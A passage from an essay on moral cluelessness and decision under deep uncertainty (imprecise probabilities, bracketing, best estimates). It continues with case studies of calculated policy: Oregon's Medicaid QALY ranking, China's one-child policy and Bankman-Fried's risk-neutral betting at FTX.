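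Rejecting a step is probably the less serious problem for most donors, who rarely choose between saving millions and saving billions. It also avoids the advice to keep accepting double-or-nothing bets until ruin is almost certain. The problem is more serious for a government preparing for a pandemic or nuclear war, because a ceiling low enough to stop the mugger may also lead the government to undervalue the difference between a terrible disaster and one that kills everybody.

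## Consequences that nobody can foresee

A ceiling on value limits how much a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can count. It does not help with ordinary acts whose later effects are probably enormous but could be good or bad. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that almost every act is like this, and that consequentialists therefore have no idea what they ought to do.

Mogensen (2019) illustrates the worry in *Maximal cluelessness* with a story from the German city of Passau. Johann Kühberger, who directed the music at the cathedral, reportedly told his successor that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys. Anyone who saw the rescue would have called it a good act.

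### Lenman's argument

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If consequentialism is true, what we ought to do depends on all the consequences of each act, however distant.
2. Almost every act changes who is born later, and the effects of those people's lives continue without any known limit.
3. Taken together, these effects nearly always matter more than the ones we can foresee.
4. We have no idea whether they are good or bad overall.
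5. So if consequentialism is true, we have no idea what we ought to do.
6. An adequate moral theory must give us some idea what to do.
7. So consequentialism is not an adequate moral theory.

The second premise is hard to deny, though it sounds exaggerated. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping on her way home to help an old woman across the road. Both then reach every later point on their journeys at a slightly different time, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A few seconds' difference almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of helping the woman.

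The number of people whose existence depends on an act grows with each generation. This counts against the suggestion by G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart, both consequentialists, that an act's effects die away like ripples on a pond. The good and bad effects partly cancel out, but what remains is usually large. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The total will be about 80 units away from zero on average, and it has less than a 1 per cent chance of being exactly zero. If helping the woman is worth one unit in itself, the later effects will almost certainly outweigh it.

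### When unknown effects cancel in expectation

Consequentialists can reply that people should choose by expected value. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If we give the two stories equal probability, they cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects will not. The expected value of helping is then one unit higher, although the chance that it will turn out better is barely above 50 per cent.

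Lenman objected that this reply needs a principle of indifference, a rule that gives possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Such rules can give contradictory results. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and we know only that each cover has a single colour. The rule gives red a probability of one half if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if we divide them into ten different colours.

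Greaves accepts that an unrestricted principle fails, but she thinks some restricted version must be right, because otherwise we could not say why it is unreasonable to be 90 per cent sure that an unfamiliar coin will land heads. Nobody has worked out exactly what the restrictions should be. The principle still seems to apply to the case of the old woman, since each story about helping her has an exact counterpart about not helping her. Greaves calls our ignorance in such cases *simple* cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

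Lenman also thought that a consequentialist's reason to save a life would be extremely weak, given how much else is at stake. But if the unknown effects cancel in expectation, the expected benefit of saving the life is still one life, however uncertain those effects are.

### When there are weighty reasons on both sides

In other cases the unknown effects do not come in matching pairs. Greaves calls our cluelessness *complex* when we have some reason to think one act will tend to have much better long-run effects, some reason to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

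Mogensen's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets and has been repeatedly recommended by GiveWell. Mogensen compares it with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, such as a day as Batman's sidekick, at an average cost of about $7,500. According to GiveWell's 2018 figures, nets could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The nets' direct benefit is greater, but preventing deaths also affects how many people there will be. More children survive, and parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. Some studies find that the fall in births fully offsets the lives saved, while others find only a partial offset.

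Even if researchers settled that question, they would still have to decide whether a larger population is good. More people put more strain on land and wildlife, but they also produce more inventions. Their existence may also be good in itself if their lives are worth living. Private funding for nets might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and because so many future lives are possible, even a tiny change could matter more than the lives of the children whom the nets save.

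The argument that the world is overpopulated and the argument that it is underpopulated rest on different evidence, so no plausible principle of indifference requires us to give them equal weight.

### A set of probabilities

Someone estimating the chance that nets will do long-run harm might say 40 per cent, but be unable to explain why it should not be 60. Greaves and Mogensen therefore consider *imprecise probabilities*, which represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability assignments instead of one. Roughly, the set contains every assignment that fits the evidence. Mogensen combines this with the *maximality rule*, which permits an option unless another has a higher expected value under every assignment in the set.

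*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates Mogensen's (2021) argument with an example in which the future is worth −100 if natural resources run out and 50 if they do not.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future if resources run out | Future if they do not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor pays for the wish, the probability that resources run out is 0.3, and the expected value is 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If the donor pays for nets, the probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The expected value of the nets is 15 at 0.3 and −60 at 0.8. Neither option is better at every probability in the set, so the maximality rule permits both.

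The children's benefits, 10 and 1, hardly affect the result. Nets have the higher expected value only if the probability of running out is below 0.36, so the extra 9 points for the malaria child offset an increase of only 6 percentage points in the risk of depletion. These numbers are invented, but the same would be true of any realistic version if the far-future stakes are much larger than the present ones.

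The maximality rule has drawbacks, some of which Mogensen acknowledges. Suppose you think the chance of rain is somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees you $5. But each bet alone has a positive expected value at some probabilities in that range and a negative one at others, so the rule allows you to refuse first one and then the other.

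A stricter rule would choose the option with the best worst case. In the donation example, that means granting the wish, since 6 is more than −60. Mogensen thinks that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely does not require it. He claims only that nobody has ruled out the maximality rule. He admits that he cannot prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must be spread widely enough to leave the two charities unranked, and he relies largely on intuition for this step. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists are right about nets, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports their view, gives the far future its full weight and takes our ignorance seriously.

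### Setting aside what we cannot compare

Kollin and colleagues want to keep both the ignorance and the ordinary judgment that nets are the better choice. On their proposal, which they call *bracketing*, a donor sets aside the effects that she cannot compare and decides on the rest. They develop two versions:

- *Bottom-up bracketing* considers one beneficiary at a time. It leaves out everyone for whom we cannot say which option is better, then adds up the value for those who remain.
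- *Top-down bracketing* considers groups. It looks for groups whose combined totals we can compare and which we cannot enlarge without losing the comparison. It then ranks an option higher if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

In the donation case, "the future" counts as a single beneficiary. Kollin and colleagues hold that neither option is better for it, so both versions leave it out. The comparison then favours nets by 10 to 1.

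Their figures do not quite produce this result. On their definition, one option is better than another if its expected value is never lower and sometimes higher. If the probability of depletion with nets is between 0.3 and 0.8, the future has an expected value of at most 5 if the donor buys nets, and exactly 5 if she grants the wish. The wish is therefore better for the future, so the future must stay in the comparison, and neither version of bracketing gives a verdict. Starting the range at 0.2 solves the problem, because nets might then also make depletion less likely. The future's expected value with nets then runs from −70 to 20, which could be above or below 5. Neither option is better for the future, so the future can be left out, and both versions favour nets. Bracketing therefore lets a donor ignore a distant effect only if it might be either good or bad. She cannot ignore one that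 she knows can only be harmful, even if she is unsure of its size.

### What bracketing costs

The bottom-up version violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that an option is better if it turns out better whatever the facts are. In this example, adapted from Kollin and colleagues, the probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 1.

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
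| Option A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cara 0 (total 11) | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cara 10 (total 11) |
| Option B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cara 20 (total 20) | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cara 0 (total 20) |

Option B has the higher total in any weather. But Ben does better with A if rain is likely and with B if it is not, and the opposite is true of Cara. Bottom-up bracketing leaves both of them out and favours A because Ann gains one point from it. Top-down bracketing favours B because the three people's combined totals can be compared, 20 for B against 11 for A. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

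The pseudonymous critic Impartial Partially (2026) argues in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* that they chose the wrong version of bracketing. An altruist who cares about individuals should ask what each person has at stake before combining those stakes. Ann could object to B, but given what we know, neither Ben nor Cara could object to A. Top-down bracketing counts Ben and Cara in favour of B, although neither has a definite reason to prefer it.

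This is a fair account of what each person could say alone, but it leaves out that if we choose A, either Ben or Cara will certainly lose 20 points while the other gains only 10. Not knowing which of them will lose seems a poor reason to ignore the loss.

Top-down bracketing also gives a strange result if we add Dan, who, like Ann, gets 1 point from A and nothing from B. It chooses A if we consider only Ann and Ben, or only Cara and Dan, but it chooses B, by 20 points to 12, if we consider all four. Kollin and colleagues accept this, because Ben and Cara provide a strong reason for B only when we count them together.

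Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Again, the probability of rain could be anything.

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option X | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 2, Ben 10 |
| Option Y | Ann 1, Ben 20 | Ann 1, Ben 2 |
| Option Z | Ann 0, Ben 10 | Ann 0, Ben 20 |

X beats Y, because Ann does better with X and we cannot say which is better for Ben. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z beats X, because Ben does better with Z by at least 8 points, whatever the probability of rain, and this outweighs Ann's loss of 2.

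Somebody could exploit such a ranking. Suppose you have X and will receive up to three offers, which end as soon as you accept one. The first is a slightly worse version of X, the second is Y and the third is Z. Looking ahead, you see that you would accept Z rather than keep X at the last step. You would therefore take Y at the step before, since Y beats Z. Your first choice is then between Y and the worse version of X. The worse version of X still beats Y, so you accept it, though you could have kept X by refusing every offer.

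Kollin and colleagues answer that you should first remove any plan that does worse than another workable plan on ordinary expected value, then apply bracketing to the whole plans that remain. Z has a higher expected total than X whichever probabilities you use, so the plans that end with X, or with its worse version, drop out. Bracketing ranks Y above Z, so you end up with Y. This avoids the trap, but you have to refuse the worse version of X at the first step even though bracketing ranks it above Y. Kollin and colleagues are not confident that this is the best extension of the theory, particularly when you could gather information that changes which effects you can compare.

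They answer two other objections to circular rankings more briefly. If "better than" cannot be circular by definition, bracketing can be a theory of what to choose instead of what is better. If someone has to choose among X, Y and Z at once, a suitable rule can permit all three.

In 2024 the philosopher Brian Hedden raised a more basic objection, against a principle that bottom-up bracketing satisfies. He argues that even if neither option is better for Ben, the reasons Ben gives us may not balance exactly, so a small reason from Ann need not settle the choice as it would in a tie. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes what they deny, since on their view someone in Ben's position gives us no reason either way. Neither side has an independent argument, so I think the case for bracketing depends on how much weight one gives to the intuition about nets that bracketing was designed to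 fit.

### People who might never exist

Almost every act changes who is born, so it is also unclear whom to count as a beneficiary. Jesse Clifton, who helped develop the theory, finds Impartial Partially's case for the bottom-up version compelling but raises this problem in a comment on it. Suppose that Alice will have a happy life if we do one thing and will never exist if we do another. If never existing counts as a welfare of zero, Alice is better off under the first option and we cannot bracket her. The same reasoning applies to vast numbers of other possible people, some better off under the first option and others under the second, and comparing these two groups is as uncertain as the original comparison.

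Kollin and colleagues suggest that bracketing could apply to regions of space and time instead of people. This probably gives more guidance, but Clifton concedes that regions do not seem to matter morally. Impartial Partially proposes still applying bracketing to people, but denying that someone who never exists has a welfare level. If Alice's life might be good or bad, we can set her aside, but if she would certainly suffer, that counts against creating her. Many utilitarians would reject this because it treats happy and miserable lives differently.

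If these problems have solutions, bracketing favours work with fairly predictable effects in the near future. That goes against longtermism, the view that our choices matter most for their effects on the far future. Longtermists reply that some events, such as human extinction, would determine the long-term future in ways we can evaluate. Kollin and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument but doubt that we know which acts make such events less likely. For example, research on dangerous viruses might prevent a pandemic or help someone to start one. Greaves and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that no plausible amount of imprecision in our probabilities defeats the case for longtermism, though they said the case is less clear than it is with precise probabilities.

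### Acting on a best estimate

Gregory Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, thinks that imprecise probabilities are the wrong response to complex cluelessness. He would consider population, economic growth and other factors, then act on his best estimate while admitting that it is very uncertain. His estimate favours nets, because communities that lose fewer children tend to do better and he suspects that this is good for the long run. He has little confidence in this, but he argues that even a weak reason should decide the matter if we have no other.

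Lewis has several objections to using a set of probabilities. If even one probability in the set ranks the options differently from the rest, the options can't be compared, however implausible that probability is. A set may also fail to respond to evidence. If you begin with every possible opinion about a coin, then after any number of heads the set still contains an opinion on which tails is likely. You could exclude the opinions most resistant to evidence from the start, but Lewis considers this ad hoc. People also have only a vague idea of what is in their own set, and a small change to the set can change the answer.

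Lewis also appeals to forecasting. In December 2017 he gave a 10 per cent chance, on an online forecasting site, that another member of the European Union would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro by the end of 2018. He knew almost nothing about politics in most of the 27 countries, and none of them scheduled one. A single forecast proves little, but across many such questions both Lewis and the typical forecaster on the site did clearly better than chance, so somebody who refused to give a number would have turned down good bets.

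This is good evidence that rough numbers can be informative even when the person giving them cannot fully justify them. But political forecasters find out within a year or two whether they were right, and nobody has been able to check a charity's effects over the next thousand years. The long-run questions may also require much finer judgment. In the donation case, a probability of 0.35 favours nets and 0.37 favours the wish. A forecaster can do much better than chance and still be unable to distinguish between those two probabilities.

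Defenders of imprecise probabilities therefore reply that a best estimate is arbitrary. Someone who says 0.35 has no reason to prefer it to 0.37, but the decision depends on the estimate. Taking the middle of the range does not help much. If the range is 0.3 to 0.8, the middle is 0.55, which gives nets an expected value of −22.5 and makes the wish the better choice. If the range is 0.2 to 0.5, the middle is 0.35 and nets are better.

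As Lewis says, the ends of a range can be arbitrary too. If the range for nets began at 0.37 instead of 0.3, the wish would be better at every probability in the range. But a range does not always need sharp ends. If the evidence clearly allows both 0.2 and 0.6, the comparison is open wherever the range stops, whereas a best estimate always has to fall on one side of 0.36.

The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. When the maximality rule permits both charities, a donor may follow her best guess and buy nets. Lewis goes further and says she *should* follow that guess.

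He also thinks the more important decision is often what to investigate. No amount of study would show which hand movements prevent hurricanes, so we can ignore such effects. But our opinions about whether economic growth is good for the long run are fragile, meaning we would expect them to change after a week's thought. Lewis argues that effective altruists have spent too much effort refining estimates of how many deaths nets prevent and too little on questions like the one about growth. That advice is sensible if research can reduce our uncertainty enough to decide between the options. If it narrowed the range for nets from 0.2–0.8 to 0.3–0.5, their expected value would still run from −15 to 15, and the comparison with the wish would remain unresolved.

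### Whether other moral theories escape

Lenman aimed his argument at consequentialism, but Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. A government deciding whether to go to war cannot ignore what the war will lead to, whatever theory its ministers hold. Someone who believes in duties has another basis for choosing when she cannot tell which option has better consequences. A doctor can treat her patient because she owes it to him. But a donor choosing between two charities usually has no special duty to either, so she still has to compare consequences.

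Some other theories may do even worse. Mogensen and MacAskill argued in 2021 that if the reason not to cause harm is stronger than the reason to benefit people, ordinary life becomes very hard to justify. Driving to the shops changes who is born, and so indirectly leads to a great many deaths while preventing many others. If the harms count for more, the safest course is apparently to do as little as possible. A believer in duties can answer that such remote effects don't count as harms one *does*, but must then explain which effects do.

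Utilitarianism is still more exposed to this problem than most theories, because it gives a stranger a thousand years from now the same weight as a neighbour. A utilitarian could give less weight to later effects, as many economists do. Kollin and colleagues object that this is hard to defend and does not fit the problem, since we can be more clueless about some early effects than about later ones.

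Utilitarians can also reject Lenman's premise that an adequate moral theory must guide us, and defend their theory only as an account of what makes actions right. But this defence does not help a donor who has to choose, and judging her options by expected value helps her only if her evidence supports ranking them.

Greaves notes that everyday choices, such as choosing a career or deciding whether to have children, have the same structure, with good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people choose somewhat arbitrarily and are not especially troubled by it. Greaves suggests that donors who feel paralysed may be making too much of the arbitrariness, or that their discomfort has some other source.

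## Oregon's health list, China's one-child policy and FTX

Officials in Oregon and China, and the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, all said they were choosing by calculation, and their decisions affected far more people than one donor's choice of charity. Oregon withdrew its first calculation before anyone lost treatment because of it, while China's leaders enforced theirs. FTX's founder talked about expected value for years and then committed fraud, but it is unclear how closely the two were connected.

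### Oregon puts a price on a year of health

In 1987 Oregon's legislature moved money from organ transplants to prenatal care within Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans. That December a seven-year-old boy, Coby Howard, died after Medicaid would not pay for his bone marrow transplant. *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) describes how John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, argued that thousands of poor Oregonians lacked even basic care. A 1989 law promised Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line, and limited the cost by covering fewer treatments. An eleven-member commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would fund as many as it could afford, starting from the top.

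The commission first tried to get the most health for the money. According to Coffman (2007), in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, it found no earlier attempt anywhere in the world to borrow from. It paired each condition with a treatment and gave each pair a score:

score = cost of treatment / (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

A treatment's score was its cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), so treatments with low scores ranked near the top. Doctors estimated how patients would be doing after five years with and without treatment. The weights for symptoms and disabilities came from a telephone survey of 1,001 residents.

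The fullest account of the method is a 1992 evaluation by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress. Terdal (2024) sent it to Oregon's legislature, along with other documents from the time, in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. OTA uses the example of surgery for children with chronic ear infections. Average quality of life was 0.962 with surgery and 0.721 without, a gain of 0.241. Over 69 years, that gain adds up to 16.6 QALYs. The surgery cost $1,500, or about $90 per QALY.

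The inputs look odd, though. The doctors estimated that an untreated child had a 15 per cent chance of dying within five years, which is hard to believe of an ear infection in the United States. If surgery prevented no deaths, and the children it supposedly saved would have been healthy anyway, it would cost about $215 per QALY.

Sources differ on the length of the draft list. Perry and Hotze mention about 2,000 procedures, while Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, give 709 pairs. OTA reports that the doctors' groups drew up about 1,600 pairs for ranking, and that the commission later merged these into the 709 on its replacement list of May 1991. The May 1990 draft therefore probably had about 1,600 pairs.

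### Tooth caps and appendicitis

Oregon's draft list became notorious for ranking a dental treatment alongside emergency surgery. David Hadorn, a physician who studied health policy, published the figures in 1991 in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*. The last column here is derived from the others.

| Treatment | Rank | Cost | Gain in quality of life | Years | Cost per QALY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
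| Tooth capping | 371 | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 372 | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | $118 |
| Splints for a painful jaw joint | 376 | $99 | 0.16 | 5 | $123 |
| Surgery for appendicitis | 377 | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123 |

Untreated appendicitis can be fatal, and so can an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb. On these figures, capping 146 teeth produces as much health benefit as saving one person with appendicitis, and costs slightly less.

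Dental caps and appendicitis surgery were both in roughly the top quarter of the list, so Oregon would probably have covered both. It would have covered only the caps if the legislature had stopped paying somewhere in the six places between them. Perry and Hotze carefully write that this might "possibly" have happened, but people often describe the list as a plan to pay for teeth and let appendicitis patients die. The commission found the order so counterintuitive that it never sent the draft to the legislature.

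Hadorn thought the ranking failed because cost-effectiveness leaves out the "rule of rescue", people's strong wish to save an identifiable person from death even when the money would produce more health elsewhere. He thought better figures would not help, because the public would still want expensive life-saving treatments ranked higher.

David Eddy, a physician who helped to develop cost-effectiveness analysis in medicine, put more of the blame on how Oregon had carried out the analysis. According to *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to a medical journal, he concluded that the costs contained errors, the descriptions of health states were imprecise, and the commission had misapplied its method. Eddy also listed the rule of rescue among the values the commission had left out, so he and Hadorn disagreed less than people sometimes suggest.

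The tooth cap example supports Eddy. The price is probably right, since the treatment was for an exposed or nearly exposed nerve, which a dentist can cover with a cheap dressing. But a gain of 0.08 for four years equals 117 days of healthy life, and few people would give up four months of life to have a tooth capped. If the true gain were 0.01, a cap would cost about $950 per QALY and rank far below appendicitis. Baron and Ubel cite an earlier study that found the same kind of exaggeration. On a scale from death at 0 to perfect health at 100, people rated a pea-sized cyst on the hand that hurt mildly once a month at 92, which makes it about a twelfth as bad as death.

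*Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, the 1990 list had a correlation of 0.99 with Oregon's own data but −0.08 with the published estimates. The commission had applied its formula faithfully to figures that bore almost no relation to the published research. The 1991 list, which relied much more on the commissioners' judgment, matched the published estimates better, with a correlation of 0.39.

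These correlations are strong evidence that the data were bad, but they don't refute Hadorn. At a gain of 0.01 per tooth, capping about 1,160 teeth would still count as much as saving one life from appendicitis. Some people will reject that exchange however many teeth are capped, though a utilitarian has to accept it at some number.

Baron and Ubel tested whether the urge to rescue is partly a failure to notice costs. Seventy people rated 16 treatments, taking the price of each into account, and then saw a list ranked by their own ratings. Forty-seven wanted to change the order, and they tended to move expensive treatments up, even though the list still showed the prices. The tendency was weak, with an average correlation of 0.11 between the changes and the cost. The result suggests that some people object to such lists because they look at the benefit to each patient and forget how many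 patients the same money could help.

### Disability and the end of the list

For its second attempt, the commission sorted treatments into 17 categories, such as maternity care and treatments that prevent death. It ranked the categories, then ranked the treatments within each by benefit, ignoring cost, and then moved individual treatments by hand. The commission thought it had moved about a quarter of them, but OTA found that more than half had shifted by at least 25 places, and 24 per cent by at least 100. The legislature agreed to fund the first 587 of the 709 treatments.

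Because the plan used federal money, it needed federal approval. On 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the health secretary, refused approval, saying the plan broke the new Americans with Disabilities Act. His department objected mainly to the telephone survey, in which most people judged disabilities they had never had. The commission had admitted that people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than others did. Oregon replied that the survey had a limited effect on the final list. But when the state's own analysts replaced the survey's values with a constant, more than 120 services moved at least 30 places, and one moved 161.

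The survey was a poor instrument. More than a third of respondents contradicted themselves, and on average respondents rated stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea almost exactly as bad as a severe burn over large areas of the body. The commission had adapted its questions from a survey in San Diego, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992) gives the San Diego weights. Using a wheelchair without help lowered the quality-of-life score by 0.06 there and by 0.37 in Oregon. The two surveys combined their questions differently, which may explain some of the gap.

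Oregon's weight deducts so much for using a wheelchair that an operation that saves a patient's life but leaves her in one for ten years counts as 6.3 QALYs, while one that restores her to full health for the same period counts as 10. Disabled people had reason to object to that. But the same deduction gives value to treatment that helps somebody out of a wheelchair, and if it were zero, that treatment would count for nothing. More accurate weights would reduce the problem without removing it, because the same number determines both the value of a cure and the value of keeping a disabled person alive.

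Oregon revised its list and began using it in 1994. Tengs and colleagues report that the version it used relied mainly on five-year survival and the commissioners' judgment.

The dispute over QALYs returned thirty years later. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1508* (2024) forbids the state's commission from relying on any general measure of quality of life when deciding how valuable a service is. Commissioners may still see research that mentions such measures if a trained staff member finds that the measures did not influence its conclusions and every reference to them is blacked out. The governor signed the bill on 20 March 2024, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1508* (2024), and LegiScan's *OR SB1508* (2024) gives its effective date as 1 January 2025.

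The law may have caused some patients to lose coverage. In a presentation, the Oregon Health Authority (2024) accepted that QALYs can be discriminatory, but added that in most recent cases they had supported expanding coverage.

The ranked list is about to end for a different reason. In 2022 the federal government told Oregon to stop using it to decide coverage by 1 January 2027, and the Oregon Health Authority (2026) says federal officials confirmed this in January. Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* says nobody will lose benefits and the state will add treatments for conditions such as fibromyalgia. No other state has adopted such a list.

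The 1990 calculation failed mainly in its measurements. It also had the wrong objective if the wish to rescue people is a value rather than a bias, and better data could not settle which it is. The calculation did little harm because the commissioners disbelieved the result and had the authority to discard it.

### A missile scientist's target for China

China's leaders had a population model that they did not doubt. *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, traces the one-child policy to Song Jian, an expert in missile control. At a conference in Helsinki in 1978, Song came across European work that treated population as a control problem. Some of it drew on the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* had predicted that a growing world would run out of resources. Western economists had already criticised that report heavily, but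 little of the criticism reached Song's readers in China.

The mathematics was sound and fairly simple:

people aged *a* + 1 next year = people aged *a* this year × their chance of surviving the year

births this year = β × the sum, over all childbearing ages, of (women of that age × the share of a woman's births that falls at that age)

β is the average number of children per woman. In missile control, an engineer compares the actual path with the desired one and adjusts the thrust. Song's model treated the population as the path, with the state adjusting β instead of thrust.

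Song and his colleagues projected China's population over a century for different average numbers of children per woman. If women went on having three children each, China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080. At 2.3 children, roughly the level they assumed for 1978, it would have about 2.1 billion. If every couple had one child from 1985, the population would peak at just over a billion and then fall to about 370 million.

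They also calculated that China's ideal population for 2080 was 650 to 700 million, about two-thirds of its population at the time of the calculation. They based this on guesses about how much food and fresh water China would have, and how richly its people would want to eat. They concluded that China had to move to one child per couple almost at once.

Song's population projections deserve more trust than his estimate of the ideal population. A projection follows from the age structure and the assumed birth rate, and Song did the arithmetic reasonably well, although China had not held a census since 1964. The ideal population depends on crop yields, trade and technology a hundred years ahead, which nobody could have known. Greenhalgh argues that the precision of the projections lent authority to the estimate. Song had large computers through the missile programme, while China's few population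 specialists mostly worked by hand.

The leaders were trying to raise income per head, and Deng Xiaoping had set a target of about $1,000 by the year 2000. By that measure, every birth is a loss if total income stays the same. If 100 people share an income of $100,000, each has $1,000, but 90 people sharing it would have about $1,111 each. Income per head leaves out what the lives of the children who were not born would have been worth, and what their parents wanted.

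The model also left out other harms. Villagers depended on children, especially sons, for farm work and support in old age. Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a Communist Party school in Shanxi province, pointed this out at a conference in Chengdu in December 1979 and proposed two children per couple, several years apart. The model had no term for how parents would respond or for the force needed to change β. On 25 September 1980 the party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child. The letter acknowledged worries about an ageing population but said the problem was decades away, which was roughly correct.

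In 1983, the harshest year of the one-child policy, China carried out about 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, many of them forced. Rural resistance led the government to soften the policy from 1984, and most provinces eventually allowed rural couples a second child if the first was a girl. By the 2000s, about 118 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a normal figure of about 106. South Korea had a similar imbalance for a time without a one-child rule, so the policy cannot be the only cause.

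### How much the model changed

Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai give good reasons to doubt that Song's model caused all this. In *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy* (2015), they show that the state had been coercively limiting births since the early 1970s under the slogan "later, longer, fewer", meaning later marriages, longer gaps between births and fewer children. Average births per woman fell from nearly 6 in 1970 to below 3 in 1978, before Song had published anything on population. As much as three-quarters of the fall since 1970 came before the one-child policy. After 1980 the rate fluctuated above 2 for about a decade, despite officials' enforcement of the policy.

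Senior leaders were also already moving towards a one-child limit. By early 1979 officials were telling couples that one child was best and two the maximum, and several provinces were rewarding parents who stopped at one. Song's figures arrived when the leaders were deciding whether to turn this advice into a rule for nearly everyone. Greenhalgh argues convincingly that the figures helped to present the strictest option as the only scientific one. They did not create the means of enforcement, without which a government could not have tried to set β.

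Chinese officials have often said that birth control prevented 400 million births. Whyte and his co-authors reject the figure because it depends on the assumption that birth rates would have stayed on their earlier path without the programme while the country grew rich. The demographer Daniel Goodkind answered in 2017 that the critics had offered no estimate of their own. He compared China with other countries and concluded that by 2015 its population was 360 to 520 million smaller than it would have been without birth restrictions. The higher figure was based on 16 countries that the critics had used for comparison.

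Goodkind's range covers all the restrictions since 1971, but he also attributed about 400 million to the one-child rule alone, and this second estimate provoked the sharper dispute. Wang, Cai and others replied that he had underestimated how far development would have lowered births anyway. In 2019 Stuart Gietel-Basten and two colleagues built a "synthetic China", a weighted mixture of other countries that had matched China's birth rates before the restrictions. They found that the 1970s campaign had a large effect and the one-child rule a much smaller one, and that China's population would have followed a very similar path if the country had kept the milder 1970s policy.

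Their conclusion fits the timing of the decline better than Goodkind's does. It also fits the result in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi where the government let Liang test his two-child plan from 1985, and where the population grew no faster than the country's. But Yicheng is only one county, and no combination of other countries can fully match China.

Neither answer does much to justify the calculation. If the one-child rule had little effect, the state forced millions of operations on women for almost nothing. If the effect was large, the state succeeded in controlling births but chose the wrong target. The United Nations now expects China to have about 630 million people in 2100, which is close to the population Song considered ideal, but twenty years later than he planned. China's leaders no longer want a population that small. The government allowed all couples two children from 2016 and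 three from 2021, and in 2025 it began paying parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three.

Song was wrong to project fixed birth rates over a century, but the objective did more harm. It counted people only as a burden and gave no weight to what the state would do to them. Leaders could have tested and adjusted a two-child rule, as Popper would have advised, but they thought they had found the only solution and saw little reason to test another.

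### Double or nothing at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in 2019, said he was making money to give it away. Most people should avoid large gambles with their own money, because a second million improves a life much less than the first. Bankman-Fried argued that this hardly applies to a donor, since there are always more people to help. On Twitter in December 2020, he considered a bet with a 10 per cent chance of paying 10,000 to 1. A gambler following the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth, would stake about a tenth of his wealth, but Bankman-Fried said he would stake closer to half.

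The economist Tyler Cowen pressed Bankman-Fried on this in an interview in March 2022. Bankman-Fried said he felt strongly that a follower of Bentham should be neutral about risk to total welfare. Cowen offered him a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the only one. He was willing to play, with some caveats. When Cowen objected that playing repeatedly would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence".

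Suppose a donor plays the same game with money, staking everything in each round. The expected value of a round is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times the stake.

| Rounds | Expected value, as a multiple of the start | Amount held after winning every round | Chance of having anything left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.02 | 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.10 | 32 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1,024 | 0.12% |

After ten rounds the donor has about a one in 840 chance of having 1,024 times her starting money and otherwise has nothing, which gives an expected value of 1.22 times the start. Under the Kelly rule she would stake only 2 per cent of her money each time. The expected value after ten rounds would then be only 1.004 times the start, but even ten losses in a row would leave her with 82 per cent of what she had.

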